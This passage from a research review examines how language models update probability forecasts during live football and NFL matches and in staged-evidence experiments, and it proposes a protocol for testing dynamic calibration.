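The pre-match prompt included squads, recent form, news and any available betting odds. If the live prompt left these out, GPT-5.4 may have had too little information about the teams, although Claude and Gemini did much better. If the live prompt included them, GPT-5.4 may have given them too little weight once play began, which would be a form of base-rate neglect.

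### Why accuracy rises after a goal

The researchers also compared the forecasts immediately before and after each change in the score, which they call "a more direct test of updating".

| Model | Score changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 208 | 66.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 227 | 55.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 229 | 64.6% | 78.5% |

They caution that these gains don't show that the models predicted the goals. The gains also don't show that the models responded correctly, because this measure of accuracy depends only on which result a model considers most likely. In the three-period game, anyone who favors the team that scores first goes from 50% accuracy to 75%, whether they give that team a 60% or 90% chance of winning.

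The models' Brier scores also improved, by 8.4 to 12.1 points on the paper's scale, where higher is better. But in the three-period game, even the forecaster who overreacted to the first score improved their average Brier score.

Predicting a win for the team that has just taken the lead requires no skill and is usually right. In the 2,017 matches that Choi and Hui studied, the team that scored first won 71.2% of the time. The models' 77–79% isn't directly comparable because it also covers later goals, which can be more decisive or bring the teams level. But a forecaster could clearly get close to the models' figure by reading the score.

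Conventional models also improve during events. *Forecasting the Winner of a Live Tennis Match* (Xie and Muppidi, 2026) reports that its model correctly predicted the winner 76% of the time a quarter of the way through a match, 82% at halfway and 88% at three-quarters. In esports, *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) cites a system for the game Dota 2 that did much better with in-play information than with pre-match information alone.

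Another problem with the "before" figures is that they include only forecasts that were followed by a goal, and a goal makes some results much less likely. Suppose two equal teams are at 0–0 with 30 minutes left. In the earlier Poisson example, a draw is the most likely result, at 46.6%, so a forecaster with correct probabilities picks it. If a team scores in the next few moments, the chance of a draw falls to 20.8%. The forecaster's pick is therefore right in 47% of all such matches, but in only 21% of those where a goal is about to be scored. After the goal, it picks the scoring team and is right 73% of the time. Its accuracy appears to jump by 52 points even though its probabilities were correct both times.

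A forecaster who wrongly rated a win for one of the teams as the most likely result at 0–0 would be right about 40% of the time just before a goal, and would look better than a forecaster who ranked the results correctly.

This makes GPT-5.4's 22-point gain difficult to interpret. The researchers suggest that it reacted strongly to new scores after less accurate early forecasts. It may instead have predicted draws more often than the other models while matches were level, which would also explain its poor first half-hour. Predicting too many draws would be unusual for a language model, though. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with almost the same name, asked six models for forecasts only before kickoff and found that they picked too few draws. Counting the draws in GPT-5.4's saved forecasts would show whether it predicted too many.

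### What the saved forecasts could show

*WorldCupArena* compares its pre-match forecasts with betting odds, but not its in-play forecasts. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* notes that researchers have rarely compared in-play models of any kind with in-play odds. *WorldCupArena* also doesn't compare its in-play forecasts with a model that uses only the score and the clock, and it reports no response slopes or martingale test for them.

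Other researchers may be able to fill these gaps, because *WorldCupArena* has put its code, prompts and predictions on GitHub. For each in-play forecast, it records the match state given to the model and the time of the answer. It stores live forecasts separately from pre-match ones, so researchers would first need to confirm that the public files include them.

If the records include the minute and score, a score-and-clock comparison should be fairly easy. The tester could set the scoring rates in a Poisson model from the pre-match odds, which the researchers have for 86 matches, and then enter the minute and score from each record. The Poisson model and the language model would use the same score, so a slow data feed couldn't make one appear to lag behind the other. The same calculation would give a response slope for each goal, but it would need the exact minutes of both forecasts, because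 a gap of seven minutes changes the correct probabilities even without a goal.

A test of excess movement needs only the forecasts and the results. The 95 to 97 matches per model are far more than the dozen or so that Augenblick and Rabin's rule requires. But random variation in a model's answers also adds movement. With ten forecasts per match, variation of three percentage points would make a perfect forecaster seem to move about 7% too much on an outcome that starts at 50%. If the records hold only one answer per checkpoint, the tester can't measure this variation directly, so a small excess would be weak evidence of overreaction.

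Comparing the forecasts with simultaneous market prices would take more work. A tester could match Polymarket's historical prices to the time when each model received the score. But *WorldCupArena* includes extra-time goals in its results, while football betting markets on the result usually cover only 90 minutes and stoppage time. The tester should therefore use only group matches, which have no extra time, or find a market with the same rules.

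If each prompt included the model's previous forecast, the model may have stayed too close to it. If the prompts left it out, more of the movement between forecasts may be random.

### Three NFL games on Thanksgiving

Recall (2025), a company that runs contests between AI models, had six models forecast the three NFL games played on 27 November 2025. Recall reported that all six picked the favourite before every game and that all three favourites lost.

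Some models kept backing the favourite long after it had fallen behind. DeepSeek and Grok never predicted that Dallas would beat Kansas City, even when Dallas was 11 points ahead with five minutes left. Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Grok never predicted that Cincinnati would beat Baltimore, even when Cincinnati led 32–14 in the fourth quarter.

These errors are so large that the choice of benchmark hardly matters. If Kansas City had a 66% chance of winning at the start of the game, Stern's formula with a σ of 14 gives Dallas, leading by 11 with five minutes left, a chance of about 99.5%. The formula is less reliable near the end of a game, but no reasonable correction would make Kansas City the favourite.

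GPT-5.1 cited betting lines in 99.6% of its predictions. With Dallas ahead in the fourth quarter, it wrote that live betting still had Kansas City as a solid favourite at around −190. At those odds, a bettor stakes $190 to win $100, which implies a 66% chance of winning. By the same formula, Kansas City's chance could not have been much above 52% while it trailed in the fourth quarter. The model was therefore probably quoting odds from before or early in the game.

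If so, its mistake was to treat an old price as a current one. A model that copied an up-to-date price would have followed the game much better, but its forecasts would have shown little about its own ability to update. The models that kept predicting a win for the favourite may also have been working from old scores. The saved prompts would show whether these models were given the correct score but failed to use it.

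Three games are far too few to rank the models. GPT-5.1 cited betting lines in 99.6% of its predictions, so it must have made at least 223, but they were all about the same three games. The favourite lost all three, which would happen about one time in 27 if each favourite had a two-in-three chance of winning. Recall also found that most of the models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. These upsets could explain part of this, because even a perfect forecaster would have started each game fairly confident in the team that lost.

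Recall's scores ranged from 0.651 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.409 for Grok 4.1, but they are a poor measure of updating. The scoring favoured models that reasoned consistently over those that "reactively chased scoreboard changes", and it penalised late changes of mind, even when a good forecaster should change its mind because the lead changed hands in the last minute.

Recall also has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to be sceptical of the ranking. In its post, Recall argues that live contests reveal differences that ordinary benchmarks miss, and invites readers to ask it to run one for them. The reports of models backing a losing team are more believable because they are specific and anyone with the logs could check them. But they cover only a few games, and the model versions Recall names are older than those in *WorldCupArena*, so current models may not make the same mistake.

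### Trading agents and prediction markets

Arora and Malpani (2026) tested a language model as a trader in *PredictionMarketBench*, using recorded prices from Kalshi. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small and already old model, $1,000 for each of four sets of markets and let it trade every five minutes. On the set covering an NFL game between Buffalo and Jacksonville, the model lost $19.25, while an agent that traded at random lost $2.11.

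The model's larger total loss doesn't mean that its judgement was worse than random, because it traded 380 contracts while the random agent traded 15. Its loss per contract was about 5 cents, compared with 14 cents for the random agent. The recording also lasts 67 hours, nearly all of it outside the game. At each step, the model received a summary of prices, its cash and its positions. It didn't have to state a probability, so its profits and losses can't show whether it overreacted to a touchdown.

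*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) comes closer to measuring how forecasts change over time. The researchers asked ten models about 150 Kalshi markets at five dates between each market's opening and close, without showing them the prices. Half of the markets lasted 89 days or more, and the last forecast came 99% of the way through. For an 89-day market, that is about 21 hours before the close, when a sports event would usually not have started. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) also compares language models with the market price at the same moment, but its main tests stop the day before the market closes.

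The models in *TimeSeek* did much worse relative to the market as the close approached. Their Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so it is positive when the model beats the market. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's skill score fell from +0.167 at the first date to −0.829 at the last, and all ten models finished below −0.7.

The skill score exaggerates small differences when the market is nearly certain, so this decline doesn't show that the models responded to new information less well late in the match. If a model's Brier score is always 0.01 worse than the market's, its skill score is −0.05 when the market scores 0.20 and −1 when the market scores 0.01. The models were still clearly behind the market at the end.

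## How language models update on news and staged evidence

Outside sport, researchers have measured updating more directly by giving a model some evidence, asking for a probability, then adding evidence and asking again. Some of these studies find that models react too little and others find that models react too much, partly because the studies use different kinds of evidence and benchmarks.

### One news item against a crowd

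EvolveCast, a test by Yuan and colleagues, has 1,613 pairs, each with a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a short news snippet. A model first answers the question alone, as if on the day it was posted. In a separate prompt, it answers with the snippet included, as if on the day of the news. The researchers then compare the change in the model's probability with the change in the Metaculus crowd's.

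Yuan and colleagues conclude that language models often update in the right direction but by too little. They tested three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and three ordinary models of the same sizes. All six are far weaker than today's leading models.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is thin. When the models gave probabilities, their forecasts changed in the same way as the crowd's (up, down or not at all) only 21% to 35% of the time, and the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

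The answer scale may explain some of the difference. Models gave their probabilities as a score from 1 to 10, so the smallest possible change was about ten percentage points. A model whose estimate shifted by three percentage points after a story would probably repeat its previous score, and the test would mark it wrong if the crowd had moved at all.

The evidence on the size of updates is also hard to interpret. The main results use the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which doesn't show whether the model moved too far or not far enough. The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities but not the models'. A crowd that went from 50% to 80% would count as going from 50% to 66%, so a model that also went from 50% to 80% would seem to have moved almost twice as far as the crowd.

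### Is the crowd's change a fair standard?

The crowd's change in probability usually isn't a fair benchmark for a model's response to a single news item, because it runs from the day the question was posted to the day of the news and includes everything people learned in between. Suppose three equally strong stories come out in that time, and each should add 0.4 to the log-odds. A perfect crowd would go from 50% to 77%. A perfect model given only the last story would go from 50% to 60%, and its response slope against the crowd would be 0.33.

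Yuan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by giving the models every story since the question was posted. Agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion one, so missing news can't fully explain the low agreement. But an automatic search found the stories, so the longer list may also have contained more irrelevant ones.

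EvolveCast is reasonable evidence that small models don't follow a crowd closely, but weak evidence that they underreact to news, because the crowd can also update by the wrong amount. Many people don't return to a question every time something happens, which would make the crowd's forecast slow to change. But the volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's data moved their forecasts about 20% too much.

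*FutureSim* (2026) uses stronger models and a more realistic task, in which agents read replayed news from after their training data ends and revise their probabilities for several possible answers as the days pass. The study finds that leading agents perform suboptimally, but it treats their scores as a lower bound on what they could achieve with better tools.

### Evidence from drugs and genes

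*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) avoids the crowd problem by checking updates against what turned out to be true. Its benchmark has about 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example that a given drug makes a given gene less active in a given line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, but never the result of the experiment that tests the hypothesis. To study updating, the researchers asked the model about 768 of the hypotheses with every number of results from 0 to 16.

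They measured how much each update changed the log-odds and how much it should have changed them, judging by how often the hypotheses were true. Their slope is the change that was warranted divided by the actual change, so a slope below 1 means overreaction, the reverse of the response slope in earlier sections.

Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first. At that slope, a model that moves from 50% to 80% after seeing a result should on average have moved only to about 54%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the two leading commercial models in the study, did better but still clearly overreacted.

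Random variation could account for some of this. If half the variance in a model's updates were random, its slope would be 0.5 even if its updates were the right size on average. The response slope doesn't have this problem, because the random variation in that case is in the quantity being predicted.

The two leading models also started with probabilities that were too low overall. They ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time, but mainly because of these low probabilities, their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Half of the hypotheses are true by design, but a scientist who didn't know that might reasonably expect most of them to be false. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

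### Choosing the next experiment

In the biochemical study by Akke and colleagues, published in September 2026, the models chose the experiments themselves. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 looked for the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions in seven datasets. In each of ten rounds, a model picked three to ten candidates, and the researchers looked up the real results and added them to the next prompt.

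GPT-5-mini read each tested model's reasoning and estimated the probability that model gave to each option being part of the best candidate. The tested models didn't state these probabilities themselves. For example, GPT-5-mini might estimate that a model saw a 40% chance that the best reaction uses a particular solvent. The researchers left out one dataset whose options were too hard to separate this way.

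After they corrected for noise in these estimates, the beliefs still had positive excess movement and a negative regression slope, both signs of overreaction, for all five models and all six datasets. The result also held when they replaced the chemical names with generic labels, and when they disguised the whole task so that the model couldn't use any chemistry. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. A Bayesian also learns most from the first data, but the martingale test showed that the first update was too large.

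The correction for excess movement tends to hide real overreaction, which makes the finding more convincing. But it assumes the second model's errors are independent from round to round. If half of each error carried over, the correction would remove only half of the bias, and some of the remaining overreaction would not be real.

The estimates may also reflect what a model plans to try as well as what it believes. A scientist might test solvent A this week and solvent B next week without changing their mind about either. The researchers found a correlation of 0.76 between the estimated beliefs and the models' choices. They take this as a sign that the beliefs are real, but we would also expect a high correlation if GPT-5-mini were partly inferring the models' plans.

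Akke and colleagues attribute the overreaction to the results listed in the prompt. Models kept choosing candidates similar to those they had already seen, even when their stated plan was to explore. When the researchers removed the list and gave a model access to the data only through a statistical tool, it chose more varied candidates. It was unclear whether this helped it find better ones.

### Reasoning without new evidence

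A model's beliefs can also change as it reasons, without any news. He et al. tested this with the Martingale Score, the regression slope that shows whether a forecast's current level predicts its next change. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three tasks: forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning.

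When a single model reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions, a sign of what He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting (95% interval 0.026 to 0.048), 0.103 for the Reddit debates and 0.086 for the papers. With a slope of 0.037, the gap between a forecast of 80% and one of 40% grows by about 1.5 points with each step of reasoning. Noise in the ratings would push the slope down, so the real tendency toward entrenchment may be stronger.

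All three exceptions came from instructions meant to make the model stick to its first opinion. In forecasting, entrenchment also disappeared when two copies of a model debated each other. Twelve of those 18 slopes were negative, and none was clearly different from zero.

Some of the positive slopes may reflect how models write rather than a change in belief. People often start an argument cautiously and state their conclusion at the end, and a model may do the same. Paragraph-by-paragraph ratings would then show the belief growing stronger even if the model had held it from the start. Asking the model for a probability after different amounts of reasoning would help to determine whether its belief had changed.

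He and colleagues found that combinations with steeper slopes also made worse forecasts, and they argue that entrenchment harms accuracy. But some of the combinations told the model to defend its first opinion, which could have both steepened the slope and made the forecasts worse. The models also weren't good forecasters, since even with a slope of zero their Brier score was only slightly better than 0.25.

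Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes ran an earlier test of this kind in 2024, asking whether models that learn from examples in their prompt behave like Bayesians. They used artificial tasks, such as continuing a series of random numbers, and found that the models' predictions drifted in ways a Bayesian's would not. Their models are long out of date, and *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tasks had little to do with how people use language models.

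Kim and colleagues had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in view. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift largely disappeared when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently. Training the model to be consistent also reduced the drift, without making its answers less accurate.

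But a model whose forecasts become stable may still have the wrong probability. A forecaster who stays at 50% for an entire match is also perfectly stable. The model receives no new evidence in this experiment, so the results can't show whether it would respond to evidence correctly.

### Fresh prompts and running conversations

A tester can put all the evidence so far into a new prompt each time, or reveal it piece by piece in one conversation. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared the two on coin flips. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and had to predict the next flip after each one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is:

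(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

The first head should therefore raise the probability from 50% to 67%, while the hundredth flip should change it by less than one point.

In the running conversation, the smaller models usually stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models sometimes behaved quite differently in the two formats. The larger models differed less between formats but were still badly calibrated in both.

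The two formats differed in more than memory, though, because the fresh prompt included running totals of heads and tails, which the model in the conversation had to count itself. It is also doubtful that the larger models were overconfident. The researchers told them to answer only A or B, and treated the probability each model gave to the letter for heads as its belief about the coin. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should predict heads every time, so a probability near 100% may be a good answer rather than a wrong belief.

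A model's own replies can also affect its judgement. Samanta and colleagues had models assess how urgent a patient's symptoms were, either by reading the facts with only brief acknowledgements in between or by talking to a simulated patient. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower in the conversation. The two largest models showed no clear difference. The simulated patient reworded the facts, so the models' replies may not be the only cause.

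The order of the evidence also matters. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model and a standard statistical method the same observations in different orders. The statistical method always reached the same result, but the language model didn't. Igoe and colleagues found that one of the models they trained gave too much weight to the evidence it saw first. The effect was about 0.23 in log-odds, enough to move a forecast from 50% to 56%. Letting a model reason before answering roughly halved an effect of that size.

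### Training a model to update

Igoe and colleagues also tried to correct the overreaction by training Qwen3 on 32,000 hypotheses from each area of biology, with a reward based on the Brier score. The version that answered without reasoning reached a slope of 0.89 on their measure, up from 0.13 before training. It was the only model whose results were consistent with a perfect slope of 1.

Another version, which produced a probability directly instead of writing one, had the best Brier score of the models tested, 0.177, but its slope was only 0.41. When it moved from 50% to 80%, it should on average have moved to only 64%. This is good evidence that the most accurate forecaster isn't always the one that updates best.

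The training only partly carried over to new subjects. The researchers trained this more accurate version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. It kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement in Brier score, depending on the area tested. Its probabilities were still roughly calibrated, but it had lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

### Writing beliefs down

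In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a method that needs no training. An AI agent searches the web for up to ten steps before it answers a forecasting question. At each step it writes down its current probability, how confident it is, the main evidence on each side and what it still needs to find out. Murphy compared this agent with one that searched the same way and kept the same history but didn't write down its beliefs.

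The test used about 400 questions from ForecastBench and measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50.

| Model | Without written beliefs | Change with written beliefs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) |
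| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.00) |

Written beliefs helped the two Gemini models but did not help GPT-5.4. Nearly all of the gain came from prediction-market questions, where the prompt included the market price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on those questions without written beliefs and 84.2 with them, while copying the price would have scored 81.5. About half of the gain could therefore have come from staying closer to the price. Written beliefs also made the Gemini models more consistent. On the market questions, the standard deviation between repeated attempts fell from about 10 percentage points to 3.

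Murphy then tested whether the agent still needed its full history. One version kept everything, and the other saw only its latest written belief, its latest action and the result. The second version scored 2.40 points higher on the 92 questions that both completed, but the 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 4.36. Dropping the history may help and probably does little harm.

In one example, an agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one attempt, it went from 50% to 5%, then to 65% when it found President Trump's order to rename the gulf. It stayed at 65% for seven steps, then dropped to 28% in its final answer without finding anything new. The site didn't make the change in time. Total movement was 0.78, about three times what a Bayesian would expect on average from a 50% start, although a single path can't show that an agent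 overreacts.

### Letting Bayes' rule do the sums

Murphy also tried doing the arithmetic outside the model. Gemini 3 Flash scored each search result from 0 to 10 on how typical it would be if the event was going to happen, and again on how typical it would be if it wasn't. Murphy then added 0.5 to each score and used the ratio of the two as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

Multiplying all these ratios together would count the same fact again each time a new page repeated it. Murphy therefore multiplied every change in log-odds by a constant below 1, tuned for the best results, which was 0.35 in the most accurate version. For example, scores of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 8.5/4.5, or 1.89. With the smaller change in log-odds, this would raise a forecast of 50% to about 56% instead of 65%.

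On 80 questions, the best version of the Bayesian method had a Brier Index of 65.7, compared with 63.1 for the starting probability alone and 70.4 for the agent that updated its own written beliefs. The Bayesian method lost to that agent by almost five points even though Murphy chose its shrinking factor on the same 80 questions, which gave it an advantage. The gap has no uncertainty interval, and 80 questions is a small sample. Even so, Bayes' rule can't correct for poor likelihoods. One version did best with a shrinking factor of zero, which means ignoring the evidence.

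This failure may not apply to sport, because a tester can count how often teams that take a 1–0 lead after an hour go on to win. Nobody can count how often a page of search results appears before an event that happens.

### What might carry over to live events

The table compares the studies that report a direction of error.

| Study | Evidence at each step | How the model receives it | Main finding |
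|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | One news snippet, often weak | Fresh prompts | Smaller changes than the crowd's |
| Igoe and colleagues | One related experiment, strength varies | Same question with 0 to 16 results | Overreaction |
| Akke and colleagues | A batch of 3 to 10 results | Each prompt lists all earlier results | Overreaction, most at first |
| He and colleagues | Nothing new | One continuous piece of reasoning | Entrenchment |
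| Samanta and colleagues | One coin flip, weaker as flips add up | Both formats | Small models too cautious, large ones too extreme |

Models overreacted both when they answered fresh prompts and when they held a running conversation, so the format doesn't explain the disagreement. The strength of the evidence may explain some of it. An experiment on a related drug is usually weak evidence, and Akke and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models, like people, overreacted to weak signals in card-drawing tasks. EvolveCast is the exception, but its benchmark would make even a perfect model look too cautious.

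Overreaction to weak evidence could plausibly carry over to the small events of a match, such as a run of corners or a missed chance. It is a much weaker guide to how a model responds to a goal. None of these studies uses evidence as strong and clear as a goal in the 80th minute, and people tend to underreact to news like that. Models have also been trained on accounts of thousands of matches in which a team took a late lead, while the biological hypotheses may have been quite unfamiliar.

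The effects of order and format don't depend on the subject, so they are more likely to carry over. A match report that lists the first goal at the top may lead a model to give that goal too much weight. A model that forecasts throughout a match in one conversation, rather than from fresh prompts, may also be influenced by its earlier answers. Entrenchment could also appear if a model reasons at length between checkpoints when nothing has happened. Its forecast for the leading team would then rise more than the elapsed time justifies.

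Written beliefs could make live forecasts steadier, which is useful if the drop in variation between attempts removes noise, but harmful if the model keeps a probability that a goal has just made out of date. Results on Murphy's questions can't distinguish these cases, because most of what the agents found was already public when they started searching.

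## Designing a test of dynamic calibration

The main difficulty in testing a language model's forecasts during a match is separating bad updating from errors caused by a poor initial assessment of the teams, a copied market price or a delayed score feed. The protocol below is for football and for a model that gives probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. Most of the protocol's parts appear in published work, but the combination is a proposal.

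| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Record what the model knew and when | Published football benchmarks |
| Fix the checkpoints before kickoff | Published for pre-match forecasts, a proposal for in-play ones |
| Ask with and without betting prices | Published for other markets, a proposal for in-play forecasts |
| Compare fresh prompts with a conversation | Published for quiz questions and coin flips |
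| Ask again when nothing has happened | Published for quiz questions, a proposal for football |
| Ask for the forecast under each possible next event | Published, but comparing it with the live answer is a proposal |
| Sort news by strength and use two benchmarks | A proposal that draws on market and laboratory studies |

### Record what the model knows

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected pre-match forecasts from seven models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The system stores each prompt, raw answer, model version, and scheduled and actual request time. If an answer is invalid, the system allows one repair request and keeps the original answer. But it checks for due requests only every 15 minutes, which is too infrequent for forecasts during a match because the game can change substantially in that time.

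*WorldCupArena* stores the match state behind each in-play forecast. A test of updating also needs the time the latest event in the prompt became public and the betting price at the information cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) matches prices to information cutoffs in the same way, but over months. It compares each model with the market price on the date the model's training data ended, because the closing price reflects later information.

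The test is much easier to run if the model has no search tools and finished training before the match. The prompt is then its only source of information about what happens in the match, so the tester can record the match state every minute and ask the questions the next day. Slow answers no longer matter, and every model can receive identical prompts. An agent that searches the web has to answer during the match, because afterwards it could look up the result.

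### Choose the checkpoints before kickoff

Schröder and colleagues set their forecast times in advance, including 24 hours and two hours before kickoff. An in-play version could ask for a forecast every ten minutes on the match clock, and again after every goal, red card and penalty award. Writing down this rule before kickoff would keep the tester from later adding checkpoints at moments that look interesting.

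To measure how a forecaster responds to a goal, the tester also needs a forecast from just before it. The tester can't schedule that forecast during a live match, but can easily get it from a minute-by-minute record of the match state.

The martingale tests must exclude these before-goal forecasts, because the tester chose them knowing that a goal followed. In the earlier Poisson example, a perfect forecaster's probability of a home win would rise from 26.7% just before a goal by either team to an average of 39.6% just after it. Forecasts made after a goal don't cause this problem, because the tester already knows about the goal when requesting them.

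### Hide the price, then show it

Before kickoff, the four systems that Ding and colleagues tested gave almost the same forecasts as the market. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that comparing a model with a human crowd is circular if the model can copy the crowd. Researchers can address this in an in-play test by asking the same questions under three price conditions.

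- **Price-blind:** the prompt contains the match log and ratings of the two teams, but no odds, and the model can't search the web.
- **Old price:** the prompt adds the market's probabilities from just before kickoff, labelled with the time.
- **Price-shown:** the prompt adds the current midpoint between the back and lay prices, also with its time.

The price-blind condition gives the best evidence about how the model itself weighs a goal. Showing the model the old price gives it and the benchmark a common starting point, much like the known 50% in the card experiments. If the model responds to goals much less when it sees the old price than in the price-blind condition, it is probably staying too close to that price, as GPT-5.1 seemed to do in the Thanksgiving NFL games.

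The price-shown condition is closer to the way many people would use a forecaster. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. The markets it studied were about which words executives would say in earnings calls, so the benefit may not carry over to football.

A model could score well in this condition just by repeating the price. One check, described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), is to find the mixture of price and model forecast that best predicts the results. If the model only repeats the price, no mixture will be more accurate than the price alone. On a set of liquid markets, the price was more accurate than the paper's system, but the best mixture gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone.

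### Hide the model's own forecasts, then show them

A model's earlier answer can affect its next one even if it learns nothing in between. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) showed this with questions about the latitudes of cities. A model chose one of two answers, read advice that supposedly came from another model, and chose again. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half, the researchers replaced it with "xx".

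Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, changed its answer 13% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33% of the time when it was hidden. Without advice, its confidence was almost exactly right when the first answer was hidden and about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. The models in the study are well behind today's, but the design is still good.

For football, the tester could compare three formats:

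1. A fresh prompt with the full match log.
2. The same prompt with the model's previous forecast added.
3. One conversation in which the log arrives piece by piece.

The difference between the first two shows the effect of seeing the previous forecast. If the wording of the log is identical, any further difference in the conversation comes from its length or layout. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that beliefs taken from a running conversation were often inconsistent with what the model had already observed, which is a reason to expect a further difference here.

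Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma overweighted advice against its first answer, updating about 2.6 times as much as a Bayesian would, compared with 1.1 times for supportive advice. A tester should therefore report the model's updates after goals for its favourite separately from those after goals against it. Advice is a different kind of evidence from a goal, though, so the same asymmetry may not appear.

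### Ask again when nothing has happened

Each question needs at least two answers, and preferably five, from separate sessions so that the tester can remove random variation from the measures of movement. In the conversation format, asking repeatedly from one saved point captures only the variation in the latest answer. Rerunning the whole conversation also captures variation in the earlier answers, which the model reads before giving the latest one.

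Repeated questions can also show whether a model reacts to things that aren't news. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar check, a condition in which they gave the model no advice and hid its first answer, so that any change came from random sampling or small differences in the prompt. In football, the passing of time is itself news, so a no-news checkpoint has to keep the clock still. The tester could repeat the prompt with the same minute and score, and add a true but irrelevant sentence, such as one giving the attendance.

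Suppose answers to identical prompts have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The root-mean-square difference between two answers is then about 4.2 points. If that difference rises to 6 points when one prompt includes the attendance, the added sentence typically moves the forecast by √(6² − 4.2²), or about 4.2 points. A model whose forecasts move this much for no reason will seem to overreact to weak news, however it responds to a goal.

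In the conversation format, the tester should also look at the direction of the changes. If the leader's probability creeps up every time the tester repeats the question, the model is probably reinforcing its own earlier answers.

### Ask about the next event before it happens

Another check is easy to run on language models, because a tester can ask for the forecast under each possible next event. Suppose a model gives the home team a 75% chance of winning now, but would give it 95% after one of two equally likely next events and 45% after the other. Those two forecasts average 70%, 5 points below the current forecast, when the average should equal it.

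This branching check needs no benchmark and no result. It can't show which of the three forecasts is wrong, but it does show how much excess movement the model's own answers imply for the next step:

(2 × 0.75 − 1) × (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.025

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, include the general version among ten checks. For an outcome P and an event Q, a consistent forecaster satisfies:

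probability of P = (probability of P if Q happens × probability of Q) + (probability of P if Q doesn't happen × probability that Q doesn't happen)

On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check 47% of the time by one measure and 69% by another. Answers counted as a failure if they were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

Newer models do better on a similar check. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models for the probability of an outcome, then for the probability of each possible hidden cause and of the outcome given that cause, using a separate session for each question. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answers differed from the probabilities calculated from the other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average gap of 0.26 in log-odds, about the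 difference between 75% and 70%.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which separated inconsistency from noise. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini, but most of it came from answers that changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across wordings, so averaging wouldn't help.

A failure on the branching check is more informative than a pass, because a model that always answers 50% passes, as Paleka and colleagues point out for their version. Across their two sets of questions and two measures, the correlation between failing this check and a worse Brier score ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one check didn't reliably make them more accurate.

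A football penalty suits this check because the kick has two main results and is taken within a few minutes. Suppose the home team wins a penalty at 0–0 with 30 minutes left. In the Poisson model, its chance of winning the match is 73.3% if it scores and 26.7% if it doesn't. An AI forecaster that gives those two probabilities, and an 80% chance of scoring, should give the home team a 64% chance of winning before the kick. The tester should ask for the four numbers in separate sessions, because otherwise the forecaster may adjust them to be consistent with each other.

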